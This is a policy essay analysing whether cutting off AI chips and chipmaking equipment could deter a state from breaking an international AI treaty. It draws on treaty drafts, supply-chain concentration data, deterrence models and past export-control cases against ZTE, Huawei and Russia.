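# Cutting off chip supplies as a penalty for breaking an AI treaty, after the treaty has collapsed

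## AI treaties, their collapse, and the chip supply chain

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence. None is in force, but research groups have proposed several, generally centred on the United States and China because they lead the field. The proposals rely on the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors, which inspectors can count far more easily than they can police ideas.

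If one party is caught breaking an AI treaty, the treaty will probably end and everyone will go back to developing AI as fast as possible. That would do little to punish a state that wanted to race in the first place. But only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and those countries could refuse to sell to the violator. This might punish the violator in a way that a renewed race would not, but only if they kept refusing after the treaty ended.

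### What a treaty would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a processor performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025, so the ban would start slightly below the scale developers had already reached.

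A second limit, on hardware, would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared could not carry out a banned run in any practical time. The draft also restricts research into more efficient algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling roughly threefold each year.

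The MIRI draft also has trade rules, which matter most for what happens after a breach. Parties could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would weigh the risk that the buyer later leaves the agreement. Sales of either to states outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because AI chips typically last a few years, while a factory can turn out new ones for many years. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection and then withdraw.

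*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found controls on AI chip exports in only three and on chipmaking equipment in only two. The literature focuses mostly on monitoring the chips that parties declare.

The other proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look*, two of its authors presented the plan as a way to spread a transition that might otherwise take one year over many. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the timetable as a deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 once AI reaches the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips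 and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Plan A also gives each side a way to disable the other's hardware, which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* treats as central to the design.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The figure is a judgement, reported second-hand by a critic. Still, if the treaty's supporters put the odds near even, what happens after a collapse deserves more planning than it has had.

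### Who punishes a breach

Unlike domestic law, a treaty between great powers has no courts or police to enforce it, and the MIRI draft shows how hard it is to supply them. Its governing body, the Executive Council, starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Council can find a violation, call for sanctions or require a party to give up hardware, but the consensus rule appears to let an accused member block the finding. An appeal to the United Nations Security Council could be blocked too, since both countries hold vetoes there.

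The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint about Plan A, arguing that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power and hold it hostage but lacks real procedures for making decisions.

That leaves enforcement to the parties themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty whose members have no technical means of halting each other's AI work. Great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking it, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That incentive depends on whether states with advanced AI still gain much from trading with the rest, which Finke regards as uncertain.

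A dissatisfied state can withdraw legally instead of cheating. Arms control treaties commonly let a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the MIRI draft includes the same clause, on twelve months' notice. The draft also requires the departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. A state that intends to race on AI development has an obvious reason to ignore that requirement, so the treaty would still need a way to enforce it.

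### Why the default penalty is a new race

A party can respond to a breach by ceasing to comply, the only response that needs nobody's permission. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one party to a bilateral treaty entitles the other to terminate it. There is also a strategic reason to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a contest between two blocs in which good-faith cooperation by both preserves the balance of power and reduces the major risks, while a race exposes each to a significant risk of a catastrophe that would severely harm them both. If one side detects that the other has defected, it can limit the defector's lead by abandoning the agreement at once.

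The return to racing after a treaty collapses deters a state that fears the race, because that state would lose the other states' restraint. It does not deter a state that would rather race. Better inspections do not solve this problem, because even certain detection would only bring about the race that state preferred, and it would keep any head start it had gained in secret.

Such a state may have supported the treaty when it signed and changed its views later. Finke expects governments to revise their assessments of AI's risks and benefits faster than their assessments in other policy areas, and a new leadership could inherit a treaty it dislikes. Or the state may have joined to obtain chips and machines, the case that worries Scher and colleagues. A state could also sign while behind, to slow the leader, and lose interest in restraint once it has caught up.

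Gan's formal model gives more reason for hope about incentives, but it assumes much of what is in doubt here, including that both countries gain from mutual restraint. Under the assumed payoffs, a government that catches its rival cheating in time will restart development, so its threat to do so is credible. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither country could do better by changing course alone.

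Gan defines a response window as the time a country has to act on a secret advance before it is too late. In the worked example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a cheater who starts later moves faster, and by month 24 the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months. Cooperation becomes unsustainable at month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.89 months and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, still short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

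These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, and several come from the AI Futures Project's own scenario. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes the default penalty weaker the longer a treaty lasts. Another penalty could target the follower's own research capacity, since reducing it in the model lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up. New chips are one of the main inputs to that capacity.

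The MIRI draft would authorise harsher responses than a chip cut-off, namely sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the deal. This argument is reasonable while the treaty stands but less convincing after it collapses, when those same leaders have resumed racing and may care more about winning than about restraint. But rivalry also gives them a selfish reason to deny the violator chips, and cutting off supplies is a much smaller step than an airstrike.

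### How an AI chip is made

From here on, a "supply cut-off" means no longer selling the violator AI chips, their components, the machines that make them, spare parts or servicing. How much this could hurt the violator depends on how many other sellers it can turn to at each step of production.

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design a chip, laying out tens of billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which simulates the circuit and checks it against the rules of a particular factory. The factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of very pure silicon called a wafer. Over several months, its machines build up the chip in layers by depositing thin films of material, etching patterns into them and measuring the results.

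Lithography sets the pattern for each layer of a chip. The machine projects light through a patterned template onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind, and the most advanced of them use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A fab can print finer features with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and produces more defective chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in DUV.

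The finished processor is of little use for AI without memory that can feed it data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Advanced packaging connects the two by mounting them on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's AI processors, also dominates advanced packaging with its CoWoS technology.

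Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging contributes 8,100 by itself. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The table shows Akimitsu's figures, which are 2025 market data as of July 2026. A dash means only a share is available.

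| Step | Main firms | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | 86% | – |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | 90% (top five) | – |
| Chipmaking machines, all types | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% (top five) | – |
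| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% (Taiwan) | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |

The lithography and fabrication entries come from research published in 2021. ASML still has a monopoly on EUV, and Scher and colleagues give TSMC a similar share of advanced processors, around 90 percent, in their 2025 draft. The other rows use market trackers, whose figures change from quarter to quarter.

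The table omits servicing because nobody publishes market shares for it. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, much of it from the company that built them, whose engineers often work inside the customer's fab. A cut-off can therefore affect machines the violator has already installed, though more slowly than it stops new deliveries.

A chokepoint is a production step that so few firms can perform that they can stop a buyer by refusing to sell. Akimitsu's analysis shows why refusing to sell has a much larger effect than raising the price. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises only in proportion to that input's share of it. If a material makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent increase in its price adds about 0.1 percent to the cost of the chip. But if the material is essential and the buyer cannot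 get it, the chip cannot be made. A tariff or surcharge on a violator's purchases would therefore achieve very little compared with a cutoff.

Judging by the firms in the table, the main supplier states are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China, which most treaty scenarios treat as the other great power, is not among them, although Scher and colleagues note that it has an emerging domestic supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips. The penalty would therefore be easier to impose on China than on the United States, because a cut-off aimed at China would have American firms and law behind it, while one aimed at the United States would require the other four states to turn against a partner that supplies much of their design software and machinery.

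China also controls a chokepoint in raw materials. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, which gives that market a concentration index of 9,804. In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, and a year later it stopped sales of both to American buyers. Akimitsu notes that gallium then became much more expensive everywhere except in China. Supplier states that cut off China's chips would have to expect similar restrictions in return.

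### The legal tools

Governments can already order a cut-off. Their basic tool is the export licence, which is official permission to sell a controlled item abroad. The rules often include a presumption of approval or of denial, and the MIRI draft borrows these terms. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences. Its authority also covers knowledge, so an American firm may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national even if nothing crosses a border.

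The Entity List is the Bureau's register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone supplying a listed buyer with items covered by American export rules needs a licence, and for many of those buyers officials start from a presumption of denial. Because the list restricts specific buyers, it can isolate one company while its competitors go on buying, and a state can try to get round a listing by setting up new firms.

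The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad. A chip fabricated in Taiwan can need an American licence if it was made with certain American software or equipment, even if it contains no American parts. Since advanced fabs everywhere depend on American tools, the rule lets Washington restrict sales between two foreign companies. It still relies on those companies to obey, and it works far better when their governments agree. The Netherlands and Japan run separate licensing systems for the chipmaking machines their firms build.

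All of these powers come from national law, so they would not lapse if an AI treaty collapsed. This is the main reason to think a supply cut-off could outlast the agreement it was meant to protect. However, restrictions already in force against a state before it breaches the treaty cannot serve as a penalty for the breach.

Having the legal power to refuse chip sales also doesn't commit a state to keep refusing them. Under the MIRI draft, a state that leaves becomes an outsider and faces the presumption of denial, but only while the remaining parties consider themselves bound. After a general collapse, each supplier state would decide for itself, under its own law and with its own companies pressing for permission to sell. It is unclear whether the supplier states could keep a violator cut off once the treaty no longer binds anyone.

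## When a supply cut-off counts as a penalty

A supply cut-off punishes a violator only if it leaves that state worse off than it would have been with no treaty. A state that would rather race loses nothing when the treaty ends, so the other parties have to threaten it with something worse than having no treaty.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, drew a distinction between two kinds of military response to violations of nuclear arms agreements. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, separated measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement from measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected restoration to deter so little. The cheater comes out ahead if the cheating goes undetected, and otherwise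 both sides just return to where they would have been anyway. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A return to racing is restoration in this sense.

### Penalties and denial

When suppliers cut off a state for breaking an AI treaty, the size of the penalty depends on how many chips the state could have bought without the treaty, which nobody can observe once the treaty exists. Suppose a state would buy 500,000 AI chips a year if there were no treaty. It signs one, other states catch it cheating, and suppliers stop selling to it. The penalty is 500,000 chips a year. If suppliers would have refused to sell to this state even without a treaty, the same embargo would not reduce its supply, so it would not be a penalty.

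Governments also withhold chips to stop or slow a project, whatever the buyer has done. This is denial, and American controls on China are the main example. Denial can work even if the target didn't expect it, as long as it slows the project. A penalty has to influence the state in advance, so the state must expect the cut-off, believe it will last, and believe that complying would prevent it. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration explained convincingly what would allow Washington to relax its controls. A buyer that can't earn relief has no reason to change its behaviour, so controls of this kind make a poor penalty even when they do real damage.

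An embargo can be denial and penalty at once. If rivalry would keep a cut-off going after a treaty collapses, the threat is more credible but the penalty is smaller. Suppose the United States would deny chips to China whenever the two countries are racing. China can then be fairly sure that a cut-off will follow a collapse, but also that it would have faced the same cut-off without a treaty. The penalty would be largest for a state whose suppliers would otherwise be glad to sell to it, but those suppliers would also lose the most business by maintaining the cut-off.

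### The argument in six premises

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists trade restrictions among the possible responses to anyone who exceeds agreed limits on computing power. For a supply cut-off to deter cheating even though the treaty will have collapsed, six things have to be true:

1. **The supplier states hold the chokepoints.** The violator cannot get AI chips, or the machines to make them, from anyone else.
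2. **They act together after the collapse.** The states that matter keep refusing to sell, although no treaty obliges them to.
3. **Little leaks through.** Smuggling, front companies and computing power rented abroad replace only a small part of what the violator loses.
4. **Stocks run down soon enough.** The violator's existing chips and machines wear out or become outdated before it gets what it wants from them.
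5. **Substitution is slow.** The violator cannot quickly replace its imports with home-made chips, machines and parts.
6. **The loss outweighs the prize.** The violator expects the cut-off to cost it more than it expects to gain by cheating.

The evidence is strongest that the AI supply chain has chokepoints. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

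How many supplier states have to cooperate depends on what the violator is trying to buy. An advanced chip factory needs machines from several countries, so one government that controls an irreplaceable machine can block the factory on its own. Finished chips need no further manufacturing, so to get them the violator needs only one willing seller, or one customer willing to resell.

Resale and smuggling have already happened on a large scale. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. These counts are a poor measure of total computing power, since the chips differ in quality, but they make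 it hard to assume leakage will be small.

The premises about stocks and substitution depend on each other. If a violator's stock of chips lasts four years and it needs three years to build its own supply, it will never run short. The cut-off hurts the violator during the gap between its stock running out and its own supply becoming available, and a state that is planning to cheat can shorten that gap by buying more chips and starting on its own factories early.

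### When cheating does not pay

A penalty deters cheating if the probability of detection, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the expected gain. The gain includes the effects of the return to racing, since that will happen with or without the penalty. The loss is the one the violator expects, so if the violator thinks suppliers have only an even chance of following through, the loss counts half.

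Detection depends mostly on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following them from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers may be able to spread a banned training run over many small sites, which could be hard to find.

For example, in the two-bloc model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mutual compliance has a value of 1, while a lost race and a catastrophe each have a value of 0. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1.5, and an unrestrained race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *P*, where *P* is the probability that the state that cheats first wins. Complying is worth more than cheating as long as *P* is below 74 percent.

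Now suppose a secret head start raises *P* to 80 percent. Cheating is then worth 1.08, which is 0.08 more than compliance, so the threat of a new race no longer deters it. If other states have a 50 percent chance of proving the violation and imposing a supply cut-off, the loss from the cut-off has to exceed 0.16 to deter cheating, because 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. That is about a sixth of what the treaty is worth to this government, which seems achievable.

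But this calculation assumes that the violator suffers the penalty however the race ends. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all its rivals, could force the suppliers to sell or stop needing them. It would suffer the loss only if it lost the race and no catastrophe occurred, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. With even odds of detection, the chance of suffering the loss falls to 9 percent, and the loss now has to exceed 0.89. The model already assigns a payoff of 0 to a state that loses the race, so a cut-off could take almost nothing more from it.

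The required loss grows with the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the gain from cheating rises to 0.44. The loss must then exceed 0.88 if the violator always suffers it, and about 4.9 if victory lets the violator escape it. No trade measure could inflict a loss nearly five times what a state gets from the existing balance of power. *International Security Applications* puts the value of winning between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to how much it holds, so 2 is at the low end.

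The cut-off could still work by making the violator less likely to win. In the example with a prize of 1.5, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the violator's overall chance of winning falls from 80 to 74 percent. If the cut-off has a 50 percent chance of happening, it would have to lower the violator's chance of winning to 68 percent when it does happen. This matters even to a state that expects to escape all later punishment by winning, because the cut-off affects whether it wins. To have this effect, however, the cut-off must cause a shortage before the race ends.

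A violator also has ways to avoid the loss without winning. In the article that Roberts revisits, Iklé warned that a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. A state facing a chip cut-off could discourage suppliers by threatening to withhold raw materials such as gallium, circumvent the cut-off by smuggling, and absorb the shortage by stockpiling beforehand. Iklé also expected economic sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. A government willing to gamble on a dangerous race is probably not cautious, so a cut-off may have less effect on it.

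### The baseline problem

China already faces American chip controls. If those controls would have continued without an AI treaty, bringing them back would only return China to the chip access it would have had anyway. For a cut-off to count as a penalty, the treaty would first have to give China something that the cut-off could take away.

Several proposals offer access to chips as a reward for joining. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules for advanced AI meet international standards could import the most advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, chip sales between parties would be approved by default. This access gives a state a good reason to join and comply, but it also lets the state stockpile chips.

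In a hypothetical example, a state would get 200,000 AI chips a year from smuggling and its own factories without a treaty, but can buy a million a year under one. After three years, the other parties catch it cheating and cut it off. Its supply falls back to 200,000 a year, the same as if it had never signed. But it now has 3 million chips instead of 600,000, and inspectors no longer monitor them. Until the extra 2.4 million chips wear out or become outdated, the violator is better off than it would have been without the treaty, even after the cut-off.

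A government deciding in the third year whether to cheat will also compare cheating with staying in the treaty, and it stands to lose 800,000 chips a year by cheating. That loss may be enough to deter a fairly satisfied member. It is much less likely to deter a state that would rather race, because that state would keep its stock of chips and also get the race it wants.

The cut-off could leave a state worse off than if there had been no treaty, if the treaty had made it dependent on foreign chips. Its companies might have designed their products around those chips, and its government might have let domestic chip projects lapse because imports were better and cheaper. The penalty probably works better against a state that joined sincerely and changed its mind years later than against one that planned from the start to cheat, because the planned cheater would have protected its own chip industry.

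Selling chips more widely, so that countries have a supply to lose, would also make violations harder to detect, because inspectors would have to track more chips in more places. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

### Four possible violators

China is the violator most people have in mind, and it has the baseline problem in its most severe form. It can still lose mainly the support for its existing factories. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes American equipment as essential to nearly every Chinese chip factory. The October 2022 rules singled out machines used only for advanced chips, and a great deal of ordinary equipment fell outside that category. A harsher cut-off could therefore take away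 any parts, servicing and older machines that China still receives. That would be a real penalty, but it would harm cars, appliances and industrial equipment as much as AI, so it would be only loosely connected to the project it was meant to punish.

American companies can buy as many AI chips as TSMC will make for them, so a complete cut-off would hurt the United States far more than China. But the other four supplier states would have to impose it, and the United States could retaliate by withholding equipment from their factories. According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules identified 11 types of advanced chipmaking equipment for which American technology had no foreign substitute. A potential American violator would expect a very small chance of a very large loss. It would also be the most likely to win a race, and so the most likely to escape the penalty.

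If the cheater is instead one of the smaller supplier states, the others could hurt it, because none of these smaller states makes an advanced chip without imported machines, materials or software. But states punishing Taiwan would lose their main source of advanced processors within months, and states punishing the Netherlands would risk losing EUV machines. A supplier state also has an unusual opportunity to cheat, since it could divert chips from its own production lines before anyone else counted them. However, none of these states looks likely to beat both the United States and China in a race, so none could count on escaping the consequences by winning.

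A small importer with no chip industry meets nearly all the premises. It can't make its own chips and controls no chokepoint it could use to retaliate, and suppliers would lose little business by refusing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses this kind of pressure. Roberts describes how it bars its members from selling certain industrially important chemicals to states that stay outside. The penalty should work well against a small importer, but such a country probably couldn't train a leading AI model by itself. The greater danger is that it would host data centres for a larger power or pass chips on to one. Cutting it off would then close one route for leakage without penalising the larger power, which would be the main violator.

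### How much time a cut-off would buy

Gan's model of a pause gives a way to estimate how much a chip shortage would slow a violator. In the model, the follower advances by doing its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows, and by absorbing knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap. At the start, when the follower is six months behind, diffusion accounts for about 81 percent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up and must close the rest of the gap with its own much slower research, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months.

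The response window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

The critical window of 6.89 months comes from the incentives. In the worked example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A follower that the leader catches in time gets 1.0, the same as if it had refused the treaty. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Monitoring is expensive, and the most that both countries will pay for would take 18 months on average to uncover a hidden programme. At that rate, the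 chance of detection reaches 32 percent after 6.89 months, so the treaty no longer holds once the follower can catch up faster than that.

In Gan's model, a violator suffers no loss beyond the race, but one is easy to add. If a supply cut-off took away 0.5, half the value of an open race, the required chance of detection would fall to 26 percent and the critical window to 5.4 months. The agreement would then last until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. A cut-off that took away the entire value of the race would extend the agreement to about month 31. That extra year is useful, but it is a modest gain for such a severe punishment, and the agreement would still fall far short of Plan A's 60 months. The effect is small because the cut-off only hurts cheaters who are caught in time, and when the treaty is only just strong enough to deter cheating, more than two-thirds are not.

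A cut-off might also help early in the pause, because the leader can refuse to sell chips without taking on the risks of racing. Gan solves a version of the game using the catastrophe risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of disaster. With those risks, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible for the first 6.1 months.

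The table shows how long the follower needs to catch up with a leader that halts at the start of the pause. The first four results are Gan's. The last three come from putting more drastic changes into the same equation.

| Change to the follower | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |
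| No new computing power at all | about 15 |
| No diffusion | about 20 |
| No new computing power and no diffusion | about 39 |

Stopping every new chip from the first day delays the follower by about three months. Slowing the follower's own research by 25 percent would require taking away about 44 percent of the computing power it uses for research, and refusing to sell it chips takes away none of the computing power it already has. A cut-off also does not stop the follower from reading the leader's published work, hiring its staff or stealing its methods. Combining the cut-off with much better security at the leader's laboratories would slow the follower far more than either measure alone, because the follower would have to rely on its own research without the new chips needed to speed it up.

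These estimates overstate the effect of a cut-off. Suppliers would act only after someone had detected the cheating, and by then the violator would already have made some progress. It would also have more chips the longer the treaty had lasted. If the follower starts cheating in month 24 and gets no new computing power after that, its catch-up time rises only from 5.74 to about 6.6 months. It could make up some of the shortage by taking chips from ordinary customers. A company in Gan's model devotes half its computing power to improving its models, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Moving all the customers' share to research would nearly double the computing power for research and speed up that work by almost 40 percent. The civilian economy would then bear much of the loss.

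Gan says the values placed on survival and control in the game are not based on evidence. The 81 percent share for diffusion also depends on assumptions about the lag and catch-up time. In a simpler version with constant research speed, the share is 58 percent if the follower starts eight months behind and 94 percent if it starts four months behind. The game also treats the moment the follower passes the paused leader as decisive. But in the same calibration, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The follower would have lost its source of knowledge when it took the lead, and its own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. A chip shortage would therefore have more time to make a difference, provided the follower can't do something irreversible with a temporary lead.

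The result also depends on how evenly matched the countries are. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Without any new chips, it would need about 5.1 months. The chips it already has are enough for it to catch up, even though all of its progress depends on computing power, which should make it more vulnerable to a cut-off.

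## What earlier chip cut-offs did to their targets

The United States and its partners have cut off supplies of chips, or of the means of making them, to three Chinese companies, to Russia and to China's AI developers. None of these targets had broken an AI treaty, and most of the cut-offs were meant to deny them supplies rather than to punish them. The cases still show how quickly a shortage hurts the target and how quickly the target finds other supplies.

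### ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

ZTE's case comes closest to a treaty penalty, because the company had broken an agreement that specified the punishment. In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. Its settlement with the US Commerce Department included a seven-year ban on buying American goods, suspended for as long as ZTE complied. ZTE then falsely told officials that it had disciplined the employees responsible, and on 16 April 2018 the department activated the ban.

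American components were estimated at the time to make up 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's equipment. Losing them was enough to stop the company, which told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 9 May, just over three weeks after the ban began, that its main operations had ceased. There is little sign that ZTE found a way round the ban, but it had hardly any time to try. President Trump intervened during trade talks with China, and ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. The Commerce Department lifted the seven-year ban on 13 July, after 88 days.

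ZTE made a net loss of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in 2018, mostly because of the fine. Its revenue fell by 21 percent, or around $3.5 billion. That is a better measure of what the ban itself cost, though still a rough one, because sales might not have held steady without the ban. ZTE was profitable again in 2019.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was preparing to make memory chips at a new $5.7 billion factory when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2018. The American company Micron had accused Jinhua of using stolen designs. Within days, its Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended their joint work, and engineers from American equipment makers left the plant. Early in 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that production was about to stop.

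Jinhua had no established sales to lose, so the only measure of the damage is its plan to process about 60,000 wafers a month. That is an upper limit, since the company had not yet shown it could make memory chips in volume. The case is the best evidence that withdrawing engineers can disable a factory whose machines are in place, although a plant with experienced staff would probably keep running longer. An American judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges in February 2024. By then another Chinese company, CXMT, had become the country's main producer of this kind of memory, so the listing ruined one firm's prospects without keeping China out of the market.

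### Huawei

Huawei, a much larger rival of ZTE, lost its suppliers in stages. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, which stopped many direct sales from the United States. Temporary licences let some continue, and Huawei could still order processors of its own design from TSMC in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department used the foreign direct product rule to stop those orders, with a grace period until September. Huawei used the 16 months between the listing and the loss of TSMC to build up stocks.

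The controls did modest damage at first. Huawei's revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019, although one of its chairmen said this was $12 billion below the company's internal target. In 2021, according to its annual report, revenue fell 29 percent to 637 billion yuan, and sales of phones and other consumer products fell by half. Part of the drop came from the sale of its Honor phone brand in late 2020, but that loss was also an effect of the controls, because Huawei sold Honor when they were restricting the brand's supplies.

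American suppliers also went on selling to Huawei under licence. Reuters reported in 2021, from documents released in Congress, that over about six months the Commerce Department had approved licences worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei. The approvals set an upper limit on sales, so actual shipments may have been much smaller.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process, a generation of chipmaking that TSMC had brought into volume production in 2018. SMIC had used only DUV machines to do this. Almost three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei had a Chinese supplier that was about five years behind TSMC.

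By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, about 3 percent below its 2020 peak, although the controls were still in force. Much of the recovery depended on foreign supplies. SMIC's factories used imported machines, and Huawei was allegedly still getting chips from TSMC through front companies. A stricter cut-off might have delayed the recovery, but Huawei also had a large domestic market and the support of a government determined to replace American technology.

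### Russia after February 2022

The controls on Russia had the broadest support of the five cases. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, all five main supplier states stopped selling it advanced chips and many ordinary electronic goods. Russia was an easy customer to give up because it bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body.

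The first effects on Russia were severe. In June 2022 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, claimed that worldwide semiconductor exports to Russia had fallen by 90 percent. Such figures miss goods declared for another destination, so the true fall was probably smaller. Russia's statistics agency counted 3,700 cars built in May 2022, 97 percent fewer than a year earlier, and 450,000 in all of 2022, 67 percent fewer than in 2021. Foreign carmakers had also left the country, so the lack of chips explains only part of the drop in car production. The Russian carmaker AvtoVAZ restarted production with cars that had no airbags or anti-lock brakes because it could not get the electronics for them.

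Russia's imports soon began to recover. Reuters and the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found from Russian customs records that Russia imported at least $2.6 billion of computer and electronic components from April to October 2022. At least $777 million of that came from Western companies whose chips had turned up in Russian weapons. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated from trade records that Russia's 2023 imports of goods the allies had singled out for their battlefield use were only about 10 percent below the pre-invasion level. Many of the goods passed through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

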